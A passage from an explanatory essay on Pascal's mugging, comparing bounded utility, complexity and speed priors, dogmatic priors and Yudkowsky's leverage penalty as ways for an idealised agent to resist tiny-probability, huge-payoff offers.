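If utility is capped at B and losing the wallet means losing 1 unit, paying the mugger has negative expected utility whenever the probability p that he delivers is below 1/B, whatever he promises. Bostrom's Pascal puts p at 10⁻¹⁶. With a ceiling of 10⁶ units, no promise is worth more than 10⁻¹⁰ units to him, so he refuses. With a ceiling of 10²⁰, a promise can be worth up to 10,000 units, and he pays if the mugger promises enough.

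The crudest bounded function counts happy days one for one up to B and gives no credit for any beyond that. A smoother one levels off gradually, so that more is always at least slightly better. A simple example, where x is the number of extra happy days and e is about 2.718, is

u(x) = B × (1 − e^(−x/B))

The first days are worth almost exactly 1 unit each, and the remaining distance to the ceiling shrinks by a factor of e with every further B days. With B at one million the values are:

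| Extra happy life | Days | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1 | 1.00 |
| 40 years | 14,610 | 14,504 |
| 1,000 years | 365,250 | about 306,000 |
| 10,000 years | 3,652,500 | about 974,000 |
| Bostrom's offer | 10¹⁸ | just under 1,000,000 |

This curve reduces the value of forty years of life by less than 1 per cent, so a seat belt that saves the driver's life on one trip in ten million is still worth about two minutes of life per trip. Bostrom's offer, at a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, is worth about nine millionths of a second of happiness.

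Pascal would still give up something, since even a tiny chance of reaching the ceiling has some value. Kosonen notes that a bound keeps him from losing everything in one deal, but perhaps not from losing it to a mugger who keeps repeating the offer. With a ceiling of a million days, he would lose only about one happy day over ten billion visits, but with a ceiling of 10²⁰ days, he would give up as much as 27 happy years on the first visit.

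Another advantage of a bound is that it leaves the agent's probabilities alone. If the mugger tore open the sky and Pascal's odds rose to one in a thousand, Pascal would pay, as he should. Rewording the offer doesn't help the mugger either, because the ceiling applies to the outcome as a whole. A promise of x days from each of 2ˣ colleagues is subject to the same limit as a promise from one man. But the ceiling has to cover everything the agent cares about, including the number of lives saved. Otherwise the mugger can promise more of whatever is exempt.

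### Is there a reason for the bound?

A bound on utility needs some justification besides letting the agent refuse the mugger. The axioms of rational preference provide one, at least when they cover prospects with infinitely many outcomes. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3*, a post on the forum LessWrong, starts from a related argument by the philosopher Vann McGee, in which a bookmaker offers an endless series of bets to an agent with unbounded utility. The agent expects to gain from each bet, but taking all of them guarantees a loss.

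The construction works with a fair coin that someone tosses until it lands heads. The payoffs, in units of utility, could be these:

| First heads | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | +3 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 2 | −1 | +12 | −12 | 0 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | −1 | 0 | +32 | −32 | −1 |

Later bets follow the same pattern, each with an expected utility of exactly 1. Bet 3, for example, has a 1/8 chance of winning 32 and a 1/4 chance of losing 12, which gives 4 − 3 = 1. But the loss on the next bet wipes out each prize, and the agent ends up 1 unit down no matter when the first heads comes up. The prizes (3, 12, 32, 80 and so on) have to grow without limit, so the scheme doesn't work on an agent whose utility has a ceiling.

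It also fails against an agent that stops after finitely many bets, since any finite bundle has a positive expected value. McGee grants that no mortal will ever face the whole series, but replies that it would be surprising if our choices were rational only because there are finitely many of them. That is a fair point about ideal rationality, but it gives a person with unbounded values little practical reason to change them.

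The post's author relies more on introspection. When the author tries to imagine a utopia, each improvement seems to add less than the one before, as if approaching an optimum. An agent that cared only about the number of paper clips would not experience this, because it could always make more clips, and each would add as much value as the last. The author accepts that other people's values may be unbounded and leaves them to deal with the paradoxes.

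A critic in the comments replied that anyone near the maximum would care less and less about each new thing and end in a torpor, which the critic calls "utility death". This confuses utility with enjoyment. Utility in the technical sense ranks whole outcomes, and a year near the ceiling can be as delightful as any other. The agent would, however, take almost no risk to gain another such year, which is still a strange result.

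### Where to put it

One way to set the ceiling is to infer it from a person's choices. If Pascal maximises expected utility and would not give up one happy day for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of *anything*, then his ceiling is at most 10¹⁶ times the value of that day above his present utility. This avoids choosing a number arbitrarily, but a bound inferred from his refusal cannot also justify that refusal.

People's choices may also imply conflicting ceilings. Ten billion lives a century for the next billion years would total 10¹⁷. An agent that values lives almost one for one up to that total and beyond would let one person die for a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of securing such a future, since the expected gain is about ten lives. To refuse, the agent needs a ceiling below the value of 10¹⁶ lives, so most of the people in this long future would add little to its value. A ceiling low enough to stop the mugger therefore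 commits the agent to a view about how much humanity's future matters.

A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* objected that a bound at some practical figure looks like plain insensitivity to scale, while a bound large enough to need Knuth's up-arrow notation makes no practical difference. The post's author sets the bound very high, above even the good futures that humanity might reach with superintelligent AI, though not wildly above them, and says that the post is not meant as practical advice. A bound that high would deal with a threat to 3↑↑↑↑3 people if the threat were improbable enough, but it would not obviously deal with Bostrom's more modest mugger. Kosonen points out that the agent also can't rely on a limit to how many people could ever exist, because that limit might itself be enormous.

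### Near the ceiling

A low ceiling also affects choices that involve no small probabilities. On the curve above, with B at a million days, 12,700 years of happy life has slightly more than 99 per cent of the greatest possible utility. Pascal would therefore choose a certain 12,700 years over a 99 per cent chance of a longer life, however long, if the other 1 per cent meant immediate death. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity and show that, within expected utility theory, it is equivalent to having an upper bound on utility.

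Their most striking example turns on the toss of a fair coin:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ years of happy life | 1 hour and 1 second of misery |

Suppose 10¹⁰ years brings the agent extremely close to the ceiling. The other 70 orders of magnitude then add almost nothing, while one more second of misery in an otherwise middling life makes a small but real difference. The two changes are equally likely, so the agent must choose A.

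The figures can be far less extreme. If a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good, then on the million-day curve, once a happy life reaches about 69,000 years, no extension can make up for an equally likely extra second of misery. A higher ceiling raises this threshold but also leaves the agent open to more muggings. Kosonen gives a moral version in which a coin flip brings a large number of happy lives on heads and a headache on tails. Near the ceiling, a bounded utility function ranks sparing one person another headache on tails above adding vastly more happy lives on heads.

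A defender can question the intuition, since nobody has a clear idea of how long 10⁸⁰ years is. Beckstead and Thomas allow that our reactions to enormous payoffs may be unreliable, though they make this point in support of the opposite view. A defender can also say that extra years eventually lose their value, a position Beckstead and Thomas trace to the philosopher Bernard Williams. They doubt this even for years of life, and find it less plausible for other goods. It is hard to see why the ten-billionth person saved from drowning should matter less than the first.

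Another reply is that utility need not measure value, since differences in utility reflect how an agent chooses among gambles. If an agent is risk-averse about value itself, saving two billion lives could be exactly twice as good as saving one billion and still have much less than twice the utility. The agent can then consistently hold that every life counts equally and refuse to risk a very good outcome for a chance at a better one.

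This answers the objection that later lives matter less. It doesn't solve the problem with the coin, because an agent with this utility function still chooses A whatever the numbers represent. The defender now has to justify extreme caution instead of a strange theory of value. Some philosophers would also reject the distinction between utility and value. As Kosonen explains, John Broome suggests that calling one benefit twice as large as another may just describe how the two weigh against each other in gambles. If so, there is no separate scale of value for utility to differ from.

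An agent can also be cautious without having bounded utility. In Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory, a separate function r captures the agent's attitude to risk by reweighting probabilities, so that a chance p of a prize y (and otherwise nothing) is worth r(p) × u(y). A cautious agent might use r(p) = p². Pascal's probability of 10⁻¹⁶ then gets a weight of only 10⁻³², but if his utility is unbounded, the mugger can make up for this by promising more than 10³² happy days. Beckstead and Thomas point out that on this theory a bound has to come from how good the outcomes are, since r already accounts for the agent's attitude to risk.

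The coin toss seems to me the more damaging case.

The probabilities in that case are ordinary, so the agent's trouble cannot come from giving long shots too much weight. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* similarly argued that someone could value saving a billion lives for certain a thousand times as much as saving a million, yet give almost no weight to a one-in-a-million chance of saving the billion. A bounded utility function cannot express both attitudes, because it removes the long shot's appeal only by reducing the value of the outcome itself.

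### Long shots that a ceiling recommends

A bound on utility doesn't even rule out long shots. In Beckstead and Thomas's case "Lingering doubt", the people of Utopia live extremely well, and their historians have good evidence that earlier generations did too. But the historians cannot quite exclude a conspiracy theory that some past generation falsified the records to hide a history as grim as our own. The Utopians can choose a policy that modestly benefits everyone alive if the records are true, or one that similarly benefits only a few people, and only if the conspiracy theory is true.

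Suppose the conspiracy theory has a probability of one in a million. If the records are true, the world is so close to the ceiling that a benefit to one person adds only 10⁻¹² units, compared with 1 unit in a middling world. Helping all ten billion Utopians is worth about 10¹⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 0.01 units. Helping 100,000 people if the records are false is worth 10⁻⁶ × 10⁵ = 0.1 units in expectation, ten times as much, so the agent bets on the conspiracy.

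A mugger can exploit the same weakness. Suppose Pascal's ceiling is still a million days, and he has lived happily for 100,000 years. A stranger tells him that his memories are false, that he is really thirty, and that he can have 100,000 years of real happiness in return for his wallet. Pascal gives this story a probability of 10⁻¹⁶. If it is true, he gains almost the full million units, so the offer is worth about 10⁻¹⁰ units in expectation. The wallet is worth one happy day, but after 100,000 years another day adds only about 10⁻¹⁶ units. Even allowing for the chance that he is young and needs the money, his expected gain is hundreds of thousands of times his expected loss. He therefore hands over the wallet, although he would have refused the same odds as a young man.

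The natural defence is that this is insurance, since a being that has almost everything it could want gives up very little to protect itself against the one possibility in which it is badly off. This is fairly persuasive for a single life. It is less so for Utopia, where the insurance means forgoing a real benefit to ten billion people, and Beckstead and Thomas insist that such a benefit would matter a great deal even there. The problem also arises outside imaginary Utopias if the agent's utility counts all the good in the universe, because what happens in distant galaxies could then determine how close the agent is to the ceiling.

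### A floor under suffering

A ceiling alone gives no protection from Yudkowsky's mugger, who threatens harm instead of promising a reward as Bostrom's does. The agent also needs a floor, a limit to how bad things can be, which is harder to defend. One can at least argue that the pleasures of a very long life fade, but Beckstead and Thomas observe that further years of a bad life do not seem to become any less bad.

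The curve's shape also makes an agent extremely cautious near a ceiling and extremely reckless near a floor, where it has little left to lose. If the million-day curve is turned upside down and applied to days of misery, the agent would rather face a 99 per cent chance of a trillion years of misery than 12,700 years of it for certain. In Kosonen's companion to the headaches example, heads brings many unhappy lives and tails brings somebody a lollipop. Near the floor, a second lollipop on tails can outweigh an enormous number of additional unhappy lives on heads.

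The distinction between utility and value helps less here. Someone can grant that suffering has no limit to its badness and attribute the floor to an attitude towards risk. But that attitude means gambling on vastly more suffering for a slight chance of escaping it, which isn't a recognisable virtue in the way that even excessive caution with great goods is. An agent could set its floor much further from zero than its ceiling, so that the strange choices arose only when more suffering was at stake, but it would then give in to threats at correspondingly lower probabilities.

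### Better for no one

Kosonen raises a different objection to combining bounded utility with an additive theory of value. Her main example of such a theory is total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being. There is no obvious limit to how many people might exist, so the sum has no obvious limit either. To keep utility bounded, an agent has to convert total well-being into utility with a function f that levels off. She shows that this violates ex ante Pareto, the principle that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, and better for someone, it is better overall.

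The simplest violation involves one person, Alice, who is neutral about risks to her own well-being. She prefers a gamble with higher average well-being to a safe option, but the safe option can be better overall because f flattens. Kosonen's next case adds people whom the choice does not affect, to answer the objection that Alice should be risk-averse in exactly the way f implies.

Let f(W) = 100 × (1 − e^(−W/100)), where W is total well-being, and let Alice evaluate her own prospects with the same function. A coin toss decides the outcome:

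| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Risky | Alice 110, others 100 | Alice 20, others 0 |
| Safe | Alice 50, others 100 | Alice 50, others 0 |

The figure for the others is their combined well-being. Risky is better for Alice, because going from 50 to 110 adds 27.4 units of utility, while going from 50 to 20 takes away only 21.2. But on heads, the others' well-being already raises the total from 50 to 150, so Alice's gain of 60 adds only 10.1 units to the utility of the whole. On tails, her loss still subtracts 21.2. Safe is therefore better overall, although it is worse for Alice and makes no difference to anyone else.

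The problem arises whatever attitude Alice takes. Suppose she faces an even chance of gaining or losing a fixed amount of well-being, and the alternative is the status quo. If the gamble were at least as good overall as the status quo however well off everyone else was, each step up in total well-being would have to add at least as much utility as the step before, and utility would have no ceiling. If the status quo were always at least as good, utility would have no floor, by the same reasoning. A utility function with both bounds must therefore rank the gamble higher in some cases and lower in others, depending on how well off everyone else is. Alice's own view of the gamble stays the same, so it must conflict with the overall ranking in some cases.

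John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem helps explain why bounded utility conflicts with utilitarianism. If the ranking of prospects for each person and the overall ranking both satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and the overall ranking respects ex ante Pareto, then overall utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities. With equal weights and no limit on the number of people, this sum has no bound. A utilitarian who adopts a bound can therefore no longer use the theorem, which is one of the best-known arguments for utilitarianism.

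A defender of the bound can reject the additive theory. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* does so in effect, by reporting a utility function that grows more slowly than the number of people. A commenter raised Kosonen's objection, but the author did not answer it. Ranking populations by average well-being would remove the conflict, provided that each person's utility is bounded. It would also imply that adding people with bad lives can be better than adding people with good lives, if the bad lives lower the average less.

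The defender could instead give up ex ante Pareto and argue that Alice's loss matters more on tails because the world is worse off there. But nobody in the example gains from this concern for the world. Kosonen finds that agents who ignore small probabilities also violate ex ante Pareto, because a risk can be negligible for each person but substantial for a large population.

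## Penalising complex or computationally expensive hypotheses

An agent with unbounded utility can still refuse the mugger if it finds his story improbable enough. Without a ceiling on utility, its prior must penalise the story heavily enough to offset the promised payoff, however large a number the mugger names.

### Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity (K) of a string is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has a low K because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K of about a million, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Changing the programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

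The halving per bit in Solomonoff's prior, 2⁻ᴷ, has a simple origin. Imagine feeding a computer fair coin tosses in place of a program. Any particular program of L bits then turns up with probability 2⁻ᴸ. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, describe the prior probability of a string of observations x as the chance that the computer's output begins with x:

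M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over the programs p whose output begins with x

To predict the next bit, the agent divides the probability of the string with that bit added by the probability of the string so far. No program can compute this ratio exactly, but computable functions can approximate it more and more closely, as *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) explains.

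The prior suits ordinary forecasting very well. In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000), the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8. The formula 2n fits these numbers and gives 10 next, but n⁵ − 5n⁴ − 15n³ + 125n² − 224n + 120 also fits them and gives 250. If the longer formula takes 40 more bits to write, the agent starts out about a trillion times less confident in it, but a fifth observation of 250 would still refute 2n at once. Schmidhuber also cites a theorem by Marcus Hutter that a predictor using Solomonoff's prior makes hardly more errors than any computable rival.

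The same prior fails for decisions because utilities, unlike forecast probabilities, are unbounded. A hypothesis can assign an observation a probability of at most 1, so a hypothesis with a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰ can shift a forecast by at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰. As *Pascal's Muggle* points out, forecasts therefore converge quickly as the agent adds more complex hypotheses. But the same hypothesis can shift an expected utility by 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the payoff it describes, however large that payoff is.

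### A googol and a googolplex

The complexity penalty may be enough to justify refusing moderately large promises. Each bit needed to write a hypothesis as a program halves its prior, so 332 bits divide it by about 10¹⁰⁰, or a googol. If the mugger offers to save a googol lives and his story takes 332 bits, the offer is worth about one life in expectation. If the five dollars could otherwise save a thousandth of a life, refusing becomes the better choice once the story takes about ten more bits.

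About 42 characters of plain text take up 332 bits, and the mugger's full story surely needs more. A program for it would have to contain the laws of the universe he claims to come from and the state of mind that led him to make the offer. This complexity is easy to miss in everyday language. Yudkowsky gives the example of Thor, who sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than Maxwell's equations, although a program that simulated a complete mind would be much longer than one that solved the equations.

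The defence fails when the mugger offers a googolplex, 10 to the power of a googol. The table gives the complexity that would reduce the expected value of each promise to about one life, alongside Python code for writing the number.

| Lives promised | In Python | Bits needed to offset the promise |
|---|---|---|
| A million | `10**6` | 20 |
| 10¹⁸ | `10**18` | 60 |
| A googol | `10**100` | 332 |
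| A googolplex | `10**10**100` | about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ |

The last promise is only four characters, or 32 bits, longer than the one before. Even if the rest of the story takes a million bits, the prior is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰. Multiplying a googolplex by that prior removes 301,030 of its googol zeros.

### Why a steeper penalty fails

Charging more per bit does not help, as de Blanc's theorem implies, and a single offer is enough to show why. Suppose a hypothesis of L bits gets a prior of 1/g(L), where g is some computable function that grows faster than 2ᴸ. Because g is computable, a program of fixed length can calculate it, and the mugger can use that program in his offer. He promises g(1,000,000) lives. His story has to include the definition of g and the number 1,000,000, which takes only a few dozen bits. If everything together comes to 11,000 bits, the expected number of lives is

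g(1,000,000) / g(11,000)

A faster-growing g makes this ratio larger, so a steeper penalty makes the offer more attractive. The googolplex outweighs the ordinary penalty, g(L) = 2ᴸ, in the same way.

A steep penalty also prevents ordinary learning from experience. If a hypothesis of L bits has a prior of 1/(3↑↑L), a five-bit hypothesis is initially less probable than a four-bit one by a factor with more digits than the observable universe has atoms. No experiment could provide enough evidence to overcome that difference. The agent would keep the shortest theory that its observations did not strictly rule out, such as the theory that everything it sees is the result of coin tosses.

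### Charging for running time

Describing a googolplex is easy, but counting to it takes a googolplex of steps. A prior that charges for running time can therefore supply the missing bits. Schmidhuber proposed one in 2000, seven years before Yudkowsky posed the mugging, and called it the speed prior. Its postulate is that everything that takes longer than time t to compute has a total probability inversely proportional to t. Filan and colleagues study a close variant in which a program p of length L that takes t steps has the weight

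2⁻ᴸ / t

Doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit to the program. (Schmidhuber's own version charges twice as much for length.)

Suppose the agent's utility is the number of lives saved, and that computing a life takes at least s steps. A world with R such lives takes at least sR steps, so it contributes no more than

R × 2⁻ᴸ / (sR) = 2⁻ᴸ / s

to the expected number of lives. R has dropped out. Since the weights 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1, the whole sum is at most 1/s, and it converges without any bound on utility. De Blanc's theorem does not apply, because no computable function limits how long a program of a given length can run before it halts.

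Convergence alone does not settle whether to pay, because the prior also penalises the ordinary world for its computing time. Suppose the ordinary world contains 10¹¹ lives, each taking s steps to compute, and five dollars would save a thousandth of a life there. The agent refuses if the mugger's story is more than about 47 bits longer than the ordinary one. The story very probably is that much longer, and the mugger cannot shorten it by naming a larger number.

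The argument assumes that a life counts only if the program computes it. An agent that cares about its own perceptions, like the one in de Blanc's second paper, might assign enormous utility to a message that 3↑↑↑↑3 people are safe. A program can print that message in a fraction of a second. The speed prior then gives no protection, because a larger number in the message raises the payoff without increasing the running time.

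Penalising memory use instead is less effective. The mugger can simulate his people one after another in the same memory, with a counter to keep track. A counter that reaches a googolplex needs about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits, so a prior inversely proportional to memory divides the expected value of his promise by only about that number. Halving the prior for every bit of memory would be enough, because a machine with m bits of memory must halt or start repeating itself within about 2ᵐ steps. But if storing a universe took one bit per atom, a universe with 10⁸⁰ atoms would then have its prior halved 10⁸⁰ more times than an empty one.

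### Painted skies and cheap minds

For many ordinary predictions, the speed prior works about as well as Solomonoff's. Filan and colleagues prove that their variant learns to predict any data source whose probabilities a program can estimate in time polynomial in the length of the data. If the source is deterministic, the number of errors grows at most logarithmically with the number of observations, so the bound roughly doubles between a thousand observations and a million. Schmidhuber's original has the same guarantee for deterministic sources, but Filan and colleagues leave open how well it predicts random ones.

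Penalising computation causes trouble when another hypothesis produces the same observations with less of it. Yudkowsky's example of galaxies painted on a backdrop is the milder case. The observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms and the solar system about 10⁵⁷, so if running time is proportional to the number of atoms, the backdrop starts with an advantage of 76 bits. It could easily lose that advantage, because a painted sky that shows consistent new detail to every better telescope needs either a long program or one that computes the galaxies after all.

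His other example is harder to answer. He asks whether he should think that the universe is a coarse simulation of his own mind, since that would take exponentially less computation than real quantum physics. An ordinary computer, using known general methods, needs a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of interacting quantum particles. The penalty for 10⁸⁰ atoms is therefore of the order of 10⁸⁰ bits, which is more evidence than any observer could collect. Even without quantum mechanics, a world that computes one mind and only imitates the other eight billion has a prior advantage of about 33 bits over one that computes them all, minus any bits the imitation adds to the program. An agent that believed it lived in such a world would predict sensibly what other people will say, but would see little point in helping them.

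Schmidhuber presents the prior's consequences for physics as predictions. If the universe's later states are about as hard to compute as its earlier ones, the probability that it will last 2ⁿ times as long as it has so far is at most 2⁻ⁿ, so it has less than a one in a thousand chance of reaching an age of 14 trillion years. Apparent randomness, such as the timing of radioactive beta decay, should come from a short, fast algorithm that physicists have yet to find. His later paper *The New AI* adds that large-scale quantum computation will not work well, because it would use too many resources.

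Schmidhuber has a reason to accept these implications that doesn't depend on the mugger. If some process computes our universe, whoever runs it probably has limited resources, and is less likely to run a computation the more resources it needs. This argument is reasonable if one already thinks that the universe is a computation on an ordinary kind of machine. Otherwise, the computation needed to simulate a galaxy is no evidence about whether the galaxy exists. The argument also assumes that computing power is limited, which the mugger disputes by claiming to come from a universe where it is plentiful. The speed prior gives a coherent way to refuse him, but avoiding a five-dollar loss is a poor reason to accept its implications for quantum physics and other minds.

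### The dogmatic solution

A more direct approach gives extreme payoffs a prior probability of zero, or one that shrinks at least as fast as the payoff grows. Both supporters and critics call this the dogmatic solution. Its defenders start from Beckstead and Thomas's result that every theory for ranking uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. They argue that recklessness does little harm to an agent that, given its beliefs, never faces a prospect like the mugger's.

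One argument for restricting our priors starts from the premises that we should maximise expected utility and that utility should be unbounded, because helping twice as many people is twice as good. But we cannot choose sensibly if some available actions have infinite expected utility, so we need priors that rule such actions out. We will decide well if the world matches those priors, and if it does not, we had no workable way of deciding anyway.

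Accepting dogmatic priors because we could not make decisions without them looks like believing something because it is convenient. Defenders reply that all learning rests on a similar step. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times. Someone who began by treating every sequence of 100 tosses as equally likely must still give heads a probability of 1/2 on the next toss. To expect heads, they had to assume beforehand that the world tends to follow simple rules, and they cannot use past experience to justify that assumption without arguing in a circle. Defenders argue that since we accept Occam's razor because we could not learn without it, we may accept dogmatic priors for a similar reason.

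The solution still allows some low-probability bets. Voting, for example, can make sense if one vote has about a 1-in-N chance of settling an election that matters to N people. But the solution shifts the burden of proof to the mugger, who must now give a positive reason for a particular probability instead of relying on the agent's inability to rule his story out.

Everyday forecasts also barely change. If the excluded hypotheses had a combined probability of one in a million, removing them and rescaling the rest changes no forecast by more than one in a million. The problem arises when evidence begins to favour an excluded hypothesis, because no likelihood ratio can raise a prior of zero. Someone who woke up in what looked like the biblical heaven, and was still there after ten thousand years, would have to remain certain that it would end. A prior of one in a googolplex is hardly better,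 since overcoming it takes about 3.3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits of evidence.

The analogy with Occam's razor fails here because the razor only lowers the prior probability of complex hypotheses, so evidence can still raise it if the initial guess was wrong. A prior of zero prevents this. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states the companion principle in Solomonoff's theory, that no hypothesis consistent with the observations should be discarded. A prior of zero could also require the agent to reject a well-supported physical theory because the theory would let our descendants create infinitely many happy lives.

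Defenders can reply that a person who seems to be in heaven might more reasonably suspect a hallucination, although this works less well for a civilisation that keeps expanding past every limit its scientists propose. The agent can also accept that the universe is infinite and deny only that its own choices affect an infinite amount of value. The boldest reply is that a probability merely describes how someone will bet, so assigning zero need not express certainty. But the agent then admits that the hypothesis may be true and resolves to act as if it were false, whatever evidence it sees. Although this is presented as a prior, it changes the agent's choice rule and needs to be defended as such a change.

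Excluding infinite payoffs still leaves large finite ones, so the prior must also fall as the promised reward grows. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* compares different rates of decline. If the probability falls more slowly than the reward rises, the mugger only has to raise his offer. If it falls faster, he can split his request into smaller ones. Suppose he always promises 1,000 times what he asks for, and the agent gives a promise of R dollars a probability of 1/R². A request for $20 comes with a promise of $20,000, which has an expected value of 0.005 cents, so the agent refuses. A request for one cent comes with a promise of $10, which has an expected value of ten cents, so the agent pays, and after 2,000 such requests it has handed over the $20.

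The notes favour a probability that falls exactly in proportion to the reward, arguing that splitting the offer then makes no difference. This is not true in general. If every promise is worth 50 cents whatever its size, the agent refuses to pay $20 at once but pays it in 2,000 instalments of one cent, each for a separate promise. The agent can avoid this only by judging the whole series as one offer from one stranger, whatever the shape of its prior.

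## Penalising claims of unusually large impact

The mugger claims that a vast number of people exist and that the agent's five dollars will determine what happens to them. The second claim might take only a few dozen bits to write down, so a complexity penalty barely lowers its probability. The economist Robin Hanson gave a separate reason to doubt it. If N people exist, they cannot all have the power to determine what happens to the rest, so anyone who does not yet know their place among them should think it very unlikely that they are one of the few with that power.

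Hanson suggested this penalty in the comments on Yudkowsky's original post. Six years later, in *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky called it a leverage penalty, under which a hypothesis's prior probability falls in proportion to the number of people you alone could affect if it were true.

### Counting the people in control

The argument needs a limit on how many people can control the same person. Suppose, as Yudkowsky does, that at most ten decisions of similar weight settle how anyone's life goes, and that at most ten people share responsibility for each. Everyone then has at most 100 controllers, so a population of M people contains at most 100M pairs of controller and controlled. Someone who controls N people accounts for N of these pairs. At most 100M/N people can therefore have that much control, and their share of the population is at most

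(100M/N) / M = 100/N

If at most 100 people can control any one person's fate, then in a world of a trillion people, at most 100 million can each control the fates of a million others. That is one person in 10,000. If the limit is c people instead of 100, the share who can each control the fates of N others is at most c/N, which is still inversely proportional to N.

If the rest of the mugger's story takes K bits, his promise to save N lives is worth

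N × (c/N) × 2⁻ᴷ = c × 2⁻ᴷ

lives in expectation. N has dropped out, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his offer from a googolplex of lives to 3↑↑↑↑3.

The mugger also gains nothing by not specifying the amount of harm. One commenter on the original post proposed a threat to do harm equal to twice the cost of paying, divided by the probability that the threat is true. Under a leverage penalty, that probability falls in proportion to the size of the harm, so the expected harm stays fixed. If the expected harm is below twice the cost of paying, no amount of harm fits the description.

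### Why the complexity penalty is still necessary

With c set to 1 for simplicity, the leverage penalty alone gives the mugger's offer an expected value of one life, which is an excellent return on five dollars. Yudkowsky imagines an agent that haggles. It asks whether the mugger would save N/500 lives for a penny, gives that a probability of 500/N, and buys one expected life for a cent. Adding the complexity penalty lowers the offer's expected value. If five dollars could otherwise save a thousandth of a life, the agent refuses once the mugger's story takes about ten bits to describe, however many lives the mugger promises.

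The leverage penalty also fails to make the expected-utility sum converge by itself. Take the hypotheses that you can save one life, two lives, three lives and so on, and give each a probability of 1/N. Each contributes one expected life, so the sum is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which diverges. The probabilities 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … also add up to more than 1, so they are not a prior at all. If each hypothesis also loses half its probability for every bit, the sum becomes

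Σ 2⁻ᴷ × (c/N) × N = c × Σ 2⁻ᴷ ≤ c

Evidence cannot make this sum diverge. Updating on an observation E multiplies each term by the probability of E under that hypothesis, which is at most 1, and divides the sum by the overall probability of E. The new sum is therefore at most c divided by the overall probability of E.

De Blanc's theorem does not apply to this penalty because it requires the prior to have a computable lower bound. Some short programs define numbers of people that, like the Busy Beaver numbers, grow faster than every computable function of the program's length. Dividing the prior by those numbers takes it below any computable bound. The trick that worked against steeper complexity penalties also fails, because this penalty depends on the number itself, however briefly the mugger can describe it.

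### The sky opens

The penalty works well against a mugger who offers only his word, but it can also stop an agent from believing him when he offers strong evidence. Yudkowsky's title refers to this second case ("Muggle" is the *Harry Potter* word for a person without magic). The mugger asks for five dollars to save a googolplex of lives, and the agent gives this a probability of about one in a googolplex. The mugger's clothes then turn into robes full of tiny galaxies, and a gap opens in the sky that shows him at a keyboard. The agent still declines. It can believe that the man runs the simulation it lives in, but not, to any significant degree, that he will save a googolplex of people.

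It has no choice, because overcoming such a prior takes more than a googol bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimates that the strongest evidence a human being could ever receive has a likelihood ratio of 10 to the power 10²⁶, assuming a megabit of sensory data per second for a century and at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. Those assumptions actually give a much lower figure, about 10 to the power 4 × 10¹⁶, but both ratios are negligible next to a googolplex.

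The limit comes from the chance of error, not the number of bits. Probability theory allows a single bit to carry any amount of evidence, provided the agent is sure enough that the bit would not appear if the hypothesis were false. But no sane person is that sure of their own eyes, because the chance that their neurons have rearranged themselves to produce the same experience is always far greater than one in a googolplex.

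The problem also arises without a mugger. In Yudkowsky's second scene, the agent works at a physics institute, and a colleague presents simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. The agent calculates that, if the equations are true, our descendants could use dark energy to run about a googolplex of lives. People alive today could prevent all those lives by destroying themselves, so the agent concludes that the equations must be false. Dividing responsibility for the future among many people hardly reduces each person's impact. Even if each person controls only one part in ten trillion of the future, the number of lives each affects falls only from 10^googol to 10^(googol − 13).

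The agent could still accept the physics, because the penalty applies to our position and not to the equations. It could infer that some unknown obstacle will stop anyone on Earth from affecting so many lives. Such an obstacle might take a few hundred bits to describe, which is trivial compared with a googol. The agent would then predict the telescopes' results correctly, but before looking for any obstacle, it would be practically certain that this future will never depend on us. A commenter on the 2007 post had noticed a similar consequence, that building Hanson's idea into Solomonoff induction would mean accepting Brandon Carter's Doomsday Argument. According to that argument, humanity will probably not last much longer, because otherwise we would be among its very earliest members.

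### Paying without believing

The agent need not believe the mugger in order to pay him. Suppose it thought that morning that there was less than one chance in a billion of seeing the sky open, and suppose a truthful mugger would be almost certain to open it. Seeing it then multiplies the probability of his story by at least 10⁹. With the leverage penalty alone, paying is worth

(10⁹/N) × N = 10⁹

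lives. The agent hands over five dollars for an expected billion lives, although it remains almost completely certain that the mugger is lying. It would do the same if he had promised 3↑↑↑4 lives instead of 3↑↑↑3, because only the strength of the evidence matters.

The complexity penalty reduces this figure. A likelihood ratio of a billion offsets about 30 bits, so an agent that could save a thousandth of a life elsewhere pays the mugger only if the story takes fewer than about 40 bits to describe. A story that includes a complete higher universe surely takes more. But the shortfall is now an ordinary number of bits, and the mugger could soon make it up by providing more evidence, such as rearranging the planets.

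For stakes nearer to those we actually face, the agent can believe as well as pay. Yudkowsky works through the case of our own position in history. Suppose there are no aliens, and that the galaxies within reach could one day support about 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ human beings have lived so far, for up to a century each, and between them they would be responsible for all of it. With 10¹¹ people sharing responsibility, and ten decisions of similar weight as before, the prior probability of being in that position is about

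10¹¹ × 10 / 10⁸⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁸

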